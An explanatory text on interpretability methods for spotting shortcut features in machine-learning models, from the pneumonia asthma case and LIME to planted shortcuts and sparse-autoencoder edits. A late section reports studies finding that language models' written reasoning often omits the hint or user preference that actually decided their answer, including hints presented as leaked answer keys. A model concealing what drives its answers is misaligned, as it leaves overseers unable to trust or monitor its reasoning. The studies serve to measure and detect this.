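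Withdrawal makes sense when errors are dangerous and the team can't confine them, or when the model does worse than staff would without it. Michigan switched off its sepsis model when COVID-19 produced too many false alerts. A falling score alone doesn't justify withdrawal, because a model that helps prevent heart attacks can lose AUC when the patients it flags are treated and don't have one. Withdrawal also requires a working alternative, such as an older rule or enough trained staff to make the decisions by hand. An organisation that has relied on a model for years may have neither unless it has kept them ready.

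## Using explanations to find features that will not generalise

Monitoring can catch a failure only after the model has started making decisions. An explanation of which features the model relies on might reveal the problem earlier, provided someone recognises one of them as unreliable.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features.

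Another method in the project learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read the rules, and one of them predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average.

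A test on historical data could not reveal the danger, because the asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care. Suppose the records show that 5% of them died, but 20% would die if treated as outpatients. On the test set, a model that predicts a 5% risk of death has an expected squared error of 0.0475, while one that predicts 20% has an error of 0.07. The test therefore favours the first model, even though relying on it would mean sending these patients home.

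If a hospital used that model for triage, the asthma patients would lose the treatment that had made the model's prediction true, and 15 more in every 100 would die. Lipton cited the case because of this risk. Retraining on the new outcomes would correct the prediction, but only after those deaths.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have dealt with asthma, for example by removing that feature and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive care, in which case a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

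### Reading and editing an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with a generalised additive model. This kind of transparent model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The most accurate version of the additive model also had ten terms for pairs of features, which a person can read as heat maps. Its AUC on 4,352 test patients was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two less readable methods. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the additive model was also as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s, so in this case making the model readable did not reduce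 its accuracy.

Suppose an 86-year-old patient has asthma and is average in every other respect. The baseline risk is about 10%, or log odds of −2.2, and the age curve adds 0.35. If the asthma term subtracts 0.5, the total is −2.35, a risk of 8.7%. A doctor who distrusts the asthma term can change it without altering the other curves. Setting it to zero raises the risk to 13.6%, and setting it to +0.5 raises the risk to 20.6%.

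Removing the asthma feature and retraining could instead let related features, such as wheezing, absorb part of the asthma pattern, where it would be harder to spot. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing any feature can change the curves, and that the curves show correlations, not causes.

The other curves showed more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, which meant that their heart rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. The data contained no rates between 40 and 120, so if a hospital entered the real numbers, most of its patients would have values that were absent from the training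 data.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a tool for editing such curves, and used it on the pneumonia model with a physician. They set the asthma term to zero, a cautious choice that treats these patients as average. They also corrected the age curve, which dropped so sharply after 100 that the oldest patients seemed as safe as people 30 years younger. Raising that part of the curve affected just 28 patients in a sample of 5,000, so overall accuracy could hardly have changed. It fell by 0.0004, and two of the 28 went from a correct classification to a wrong one.

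Accuracy on old records is a poor way to judge such edits, since the editor is deliberately departing from what the records show. Whether to make an edit depends on the editor's judgement, and editors disagree. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to examine a loan model that predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with slightly more. Five thought the pattern made sense, because such applicants may have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed it anyway, and one of those two warned that anyone could use the tool to add whatever relationship they wanted.

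Models with more features are also harder to read. Caruana and colleagues trained a similar model with 3,956 features to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. Nobody is likely to study thousands of curves, so the team sorted the terms by how much each contributed to a particular patient's risk. This makes a single prediction easy to check, but a harmful term could still go unnoticed if it mattered only for patients whose predictions nobody examined.

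### How LIME explains one prediction

A neural network has no separate curves to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a post hoc method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), that needs only the model's predictions. To explain the classification of one text, it takes four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the text by deleting random words.
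2. Run the model on each copy and record its prediction.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a simple linear model, with a limited number of words, that predicts the original model's output from which words are present.

The fitted model g minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²),

where f is the original model, D(z) is the distance between copy z and the original text, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

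Suppose a classifier gives a message a 90% probability of being about atheism, and LIME varies only the words "Posting" and "belief".

| Words kept | Model's prediction | Weight | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 1 | 0.91 |
| "Posting" only | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| "belief" only | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Neither | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.31 |

The best fit starts at 0.31 and adds 0.53 if "Posting" is present and 0.07 if "belief" is. It is least accurate for the last copy, which has the smallest weight. A reader can see that the classifier depends mainly on "Posting", a word from the message's header that has nothing to do with religion.

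The explanation also depends on LIME's settings. If all four copies had equal weight, the contributions would be 0.58 and 0.12. With longer texts, LIME can test only a random sample of the possible deletions, so two runs may give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) concludes that users should not overlook such sources of uncertainty. LIME also cannot explain some patterns. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of patches can explain why.

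### What people noticed with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored lower than the first on held-out posts, at 88.6%. But on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, it was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the first, so choosing by test score would have meant picking the classifier that generalised less well.

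The researchers then recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each person saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions for a few posts and picked the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. They were good at picking the better one, especially when the researchers chose posts whose explanations covered many different words rather than random posts.

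Other participants repaired the worse classifier. Ten people marked words that it should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. New participants then repeated the process twice. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although no participant had seen those pages, and the three rounds took about 11 minutes of work in total for each finished classifier.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" for any image with snow or a light background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same images with LIME explanations,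 which highlighted the background.

| Response | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably caused most of this change, but the students were also looking at the images for a second time, and no comparison group looked twice without explanations. The fault was also easy to recognise, because snow is visible and a student needs no special knowledge to see that it isn't part of a wolf. Shortcuts in medical images are often much less obvious.

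### Finding a shortcut shared by many images

A person who checks a few explanations may miss a shortcut that affects only some cases. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) therefore grouped explanations by similarity in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

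Their method, spectral relevance analysis, makes a heatmap for every image in a class using layer-wise relevance propagation. This procedure works backwards through the model and gives each pixel a score, so that the scores add up to the model's output. The researchers shrink the heatmaps to a common size, and a clustering algorithm groups the similar ones. A person then examines a few groups instead of thousands of heatmaps.

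They applied this to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. The heatmaps for horses fell into four groups. One highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The remaining two highlighted a line of text naming the photograph's source, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse images had this source tag, and apparently nobody had noticed it. The classifier's test score was excellent because the test images had the tags too.

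Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing images. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture greatly weakened the classifier's prediction of "horse", and pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Like swapping the markers on COVID-19 X-rays, these edits give stronger evidence than a heatmap. Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a neural network trained on the same task.

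That network had also learned a shortcut. It accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye, and found it only after clustering them. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

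Clustering can show that a model uses several strategies, but a person still has to decide which ones are unsound. The source tag is clearly irrelevant. Hurdles are harder to judge because they are good evidence of a horse at a riding event but don't help identify one in a field. A shortcut based on a slight difference across the whole image, such as in contrast, might not produce a distinct group of heatmaps.

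### Monitoring changes in explanations

Explanations can also help detect drift after deployment. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) compares a model's feature attributions on reference data with those on incoming data. A feature's attribution is the amount it adds to or subtracts from a prediction. The paper calculates attributions with Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features can be added. For each case, the attributions sum to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction.

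This can reveal changes that testing one feature at a time would miss. Suppose a lender's model adds 8 percentage points to the predicted risk of applicants who have both a low income and large debts, and nothing for anyone else. Half of all applicants have low incomes and half have large debts. At first the two are unrelated, so 25% of applicants have both and the average addition is 2 points. For applicants with both, the prediction is 6 points above average, and each feature accounts for 3 of those points.

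Later, low income and large debts start to occur together, and 40% of applicants have both. Each feature still has a 50–50 split, so separate tests of income and debt detect no change. But the share of applicants whose income attribution is 3 points has risen from 25% to 40%. In a similar simulation with 50,000 cases, Mougan and colleagues changed the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.2. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the features gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while the same tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. A joint test of all the inputs could also have found this change.

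Attributions also don't change when a feature the model doesn't use shifts, so monitoring them reduces one kind of false alarm. When the researchers shifted a feature unrelated to the outcome, a test on the inputs raised an alarm, but the attributions and predictions stayed the same.

Their full detector trains a second classifier to distinguish reference attributions from new ones. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish them, and its weights indicate which features have changed most. They tried this on a model trained on 2014 data to predict whether Californians commute for more than 20 minutes. Attributions from California in 2018 were the most similar to the originals and those from Puerto Rico were the least similar, with citizenship status contributing most to the difference.

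Attributions can change without a fall in accuracy. In one of Mougan and colleagues' examples, the outcome is the sum of two features, and the features swap ranges. The attributions for both features change, but the model's formula is still exactly right.

The method also cannot detect a concept shift by itself, as Mougan and colleagues state. Attributions depend only on the model and the inputs, so they would have stayed the same when the restaurant owners' default rate rose.

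Simpler summaries of explanations can also miss harmful changes in the inputs. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to several datasets and checked whether the features with the largest average attributions stayed the same. In COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, they altered age and race. The false-positive rate rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group, while accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points in each. Age was not among the five most important features before or after the change, so an auditor who looked only at that list would not have seen a problem. This is consistent with the results of Mougan and colleagues, who compared whole distributions of attributions rather than only the top-ranked features.

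Zafar and colleagues used Shapley values because LIME's random sampling would have made it hard to distinguish drift from random variation. Their system raises an alarm if any one of several signals changes. It raised an alarm in every test they report, including some where AUC barely changed. They acknowledge that it could raise too many false alarms and that they still need to test it on data without drift.

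Retraining can also make an explanation out of date, because the explanation describes the model that produced it. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) studied card-fraud detection on data whose inputs had shifted but which showed no detectable concept shift. Ozechi tested each explanation by replacing its five highest-ranked features with typical values and measuring how much the model's score changed. Explanations from the old model still identified features that mattered to the retrained models, but they were consistently less accurate than new explanations.

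Retraining also undoes manual edits. If a hospital deleted the asthma term and later refitted the model to the same records, the term would come back, and someone would have to notice it again.

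## How well explanations work when the fault is unknown

Ribeiro and colleagues trained their wolf classifier to rely on snow, so they knew what a good explanation should highlight. The source tag on the horse photographs is a better example of an explanation revealing an unknown fault, because apparently nobody knew about it until Lapuschkin and colleagues found it. Such discoveries can't show how often explanations fail, because shortcuts that nobody notices rarely appear in papers. To measure the failure rate, researchers need models whose faults they know and users who don't know about those faults.

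### Models with planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained such models on hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added an artificial signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. For example, they put a hospital tag on every hand X-ray from the "pre-puberty" class.

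To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as a shortcut model if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the planted signal, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every class and all three signals.

The table gives average similarity scores between heatmaps for the bone-age task, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. "Tag found" and "blur found" compare the shortcut model's heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the signal, so higher is better. "False alarm" makes the same comparison for a clean model given a tagged image, so lower is better. "Looks normal" compares the shortcut model's heatmap with a clean model's on images without the tag. A high score means that someone who saw only ordinary images would notice nothing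 unusual.

| Heatmap method | Tag found | Blur found | False alarm (tag) | Looks normal (tag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag but mostly missed the blur. They also highlighted the tag when the model did not use it, so a bright patch over a tag is weak evidence that the model relies on it. The lower scores in the last column are hard to interpret, because two clean networks might also produce rather different heatmaps.

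Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. When the user supplied the shortcut as the concept, the method detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When the user tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the results for shortcut and clean models did not differ significantly. A related method derives concepts automatically from image segments, but it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples.

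### What people concluded from the explanations

The same team asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

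| Explanation | Not told, clean model | Not told, shortcut model | Told, clean model | Told, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The median rating fell below 3, meaning that most people leaned towards rejecting the model, only when people knew what to look for and had concept scores to check for it. Heatmaps and concept scores each helped the uninformed group too, lowering the shortcut model's median from 4 to 3. But a neutral rating of 3 probably wouldn't keep a faulty model out of a hospital.

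### A classifier in place of a person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that these similarity scores are hard to interpret and can't be used to compare different kinds of explanation. In their trial, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the equivalent of "tag found", just below the 1.000 of a perfect explanation.

They proposed a test that replaces the person with a trained classifier. Using simple pictures of shapes, they trained 100 networks that relied on a planted signal and 100 that did not. They used explanations of 70 networks of each kind to train the classifier to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

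With heatmaps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection of shapes and 99% to 100% on another, depending on the signal. With influential training images, its accuracy was 68% to 89% across both collections, and with concepts it was 57% to 74%. On the second collection, its accuracy with heatmaps was still at least 98% for images that had no signal and belonged to unaffected classes, although the researchers saw nothing in those heatmaps that would warn a person.

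The two studies are compatible because Adebayo and colleagues measured what people notice, while Cardozo and colleagues measured how much information the explanations contain. But the classifier learned from 140 networks already labelled by whether they used that particular signal. A developer facing an unknown fault could not build such a training set, because labelling the networks requires knowing the shortcut. A harder test would be to train the classifier on networks that rely on stripes and then check whether it can recognise networks that rely on squares.

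### Newer searches for unknown shortcuts

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) retested spectral relevance analysis, the clustering method that revealed the horse tags, on small datasets in which the shortcut matched the label in almost every image. The method worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the pattern. This can also hinder repair, because four of the five correction methods compared in the study require information about which images contain the shortcut.

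Correction methods based on explanations still generally did better than other correction methods. The most consistent one creates altered copies of training images that break the link between shortcut and label, without needing group labels. But choosing a method's settings was unreliable because the validation data contained the same shortcut and very few exceptions to it.

Other researchers try to turn explanations into a short list that a person can check. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) do this for sound classifiers in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They extract the moments that most affect each prediction, have AI models describe them, and look for descriptions that recur. In a controlled test, the method reliably found shortcuts, including one model's use of laughter to detect applause.

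For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to screen candidate features using examples that have the feature but not its usual label. Suppose exclamation marks are common in positive reviews. If a model calls 30% of negative reviews with exclamation marks positive, but only 5% of those without, it may be relying on the punctuation. Features that pass this screen are then tested with edited text. The screen needs some negative reviews with exclamation marks, so it can't test a shortcut that matches the label in every training example.

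Extra information can also make people less critical. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

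All participants saw eight candidates' profiles and the model's predictions for them. One group also saw accuracy statistics, and another saw those statistics plus charts of each candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. Everything was accurate, but none of it revealed the rule. The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and it trusted the model more than the group with the least information did. No participant described the rule fully, and only three described part of it. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature-importance scores, which would have exposed the rule, so the result applies only to irrelevant explanations.

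### Wrong explanations and unreliable features

Explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction. In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) compared nine methods on models that detect unusual system logs, malware and manipulated images. The methods differed greatly in which features they ranked as important. Methods that work backwards through the network identified relevant features better than methods that alter the input, such as LIME. Security experts found the explanations hard to use, and Bhusal and colleagues warn that adversaries can manipulate them. A team can check a suspected feature by editing it and seeing whether the prediction changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on X-rays.

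Even from a correct explanation, a team can't tell whether a feature will keep working. In the scanner example, removing the mark lowers accuracy by 10 points if the hospital keeps its scanners and its way of assigning patients to them. If the model is moved to a hospital where the mark is random, keeping the mark lowers accuracy by 35 points. An explanation would be the same in both cases because it describes only the model.

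*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) mathematically analyses the trade-off in removing a shortcut. Removal always reduces error in one special case, when the shortcut and the label depend on entirely separate features, and those features are uncorrelated and equally variable in the test data. In other cases, deciding whether to remove the shortcut requires data from the new setting, or knowledge of it.

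### What language models write about their own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning would be a convenient explanation if it mentioned whatever determined the answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and selecting the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

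Young ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so users who read only the final answer learn much less.

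These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59% for the same model and only 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and the judging differed too. For hints that cited a Stanford professor, an AI judge counted 53.9% of the reasoning as acknowledging the hint, and a procedure that began with keyword matching counted 97.3%. Reasoning can mention the professor without making clear that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

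Hints in a question are also easier to report than some influences that AI agents encounter during tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and then asked for an opinion. When an answer matched the preference, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

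All 15 models recorded this less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history. Telling them that somebody would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. Some answers might have matched the preference by chance, although Gema and colleagues made this less likely by using only questions on which the model took no firm position without the information.

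Reasoning can also be misleading when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports such cases on standard benchmarks. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each with a different argument. Models trained to reason did better than others, but their reasoning was still sometimes unfaithful.

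### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines unexpected behaviour in language models, using prompts that came mostly from real users. An AI investigator edits a prompt, collects new responses and measures whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the output range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

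The researchers then used these results to test three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. A second AI saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. The researchers tried three AI systems in this role, and access to the tools didn't improve any system's predictions for either of the main models tested.

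The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers trained a hidden behaviour into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves unusual concepts in the model's activity, which stand out because the prompt doesn't contain them. A natural mistake usually comes from something in the prompt, so nothing stands out. One tool's output usually described both the cause and the behaviour, but stated that the cause led to the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

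This result is discouraging for planted-fault tests, because success in them may not carry over to natural faults. But the experiment covered only behaviour that a prompt edit could explain, and did not let the tools alter the model's internal activity. The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would affect the models' own behaviour. The models improved, but a different model trained on the same data predicted these effects just as well, so there was no sign that the models had special access to their own workings.

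### Removing a shortcut from inside a model

Some methods can remove a shortcut without new labelled data. In a test described in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), the task was to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

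The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found 67 features that contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the biased data. After reading text that activated each feature, they judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession and switched them off.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
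|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the edited classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data. Removing individual neurons worked much less well, even when the researchers used the balanced data to choose them. But the researchers had planted the gender shortcut themselves, so they knew what to look for when they judged the features. A better test for unknown faults would be to have the 67 features judged by people who hadn't seen how the dataset was built.

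The original experiment used a small language model with 70 million parameters. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that removing features also improved a biased classifier built on the larger Gemma-2-2B. Finding the relevant features takes more computation as models grow, because common methods need extra passes through the network to estimate each feature's effect. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead record the features once and use regression to predict later ones from earlier ones, with a penalty that sets most connections to zero. They report comparable accuracy on shifted data with much less computation, in tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Both approaches need a suitable autoencoder, which takes a lot of computation to train and doesn't capture everything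 in the network.

### Explanations compared with outside data

Testing on another hospital's data doesn't require anyone to guess what is wrong. In the scanner example, 100 labelled images from the second hospital would give a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 45-point drop in accuracy from relying on the mark would be obvious. The main difficulty is getting the images and reliable labels. Testing for rare conditions takes many more images, since even the thousands of Indiana X-rays that Zech and colleagues used included few with pneumonia.

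Testing on outside data shows how much accuracy falls but not why. The second hospital may differ in its patients, scanners and labelling, and the team would need explanations and edited images to work out which difference matters. Failure on a small group can also go unnoticed. If a model is normally 85% accurate but wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 2% of patients, its overall accuracy falls by only 1.7 points. That is hard to distinguish from sampling error even with 1,000 images, where the standard error is 1.1 points.

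An outside test also misses shortcuts that work at both hospitals, such as relying on chest tubes. It would have missed the asthma problem in the pneumonia model if both hospitals treated asthma patients the same way. A doctor reading the model's terms could find that problem without new data, but only if they knew how hospitals treat asthma. Explanations are easy to generate, but experts must spend time reading them and following up false alarms.

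Testing on later data has similar strengths, but the team has to wait for the data. For the sepsis model trained on Boston intensive-care records, an explanation could have shown early that the model relied on the old diagnosis codes. But only someone who knew the hospital was going to replace those codes would have recognised this as a problem.
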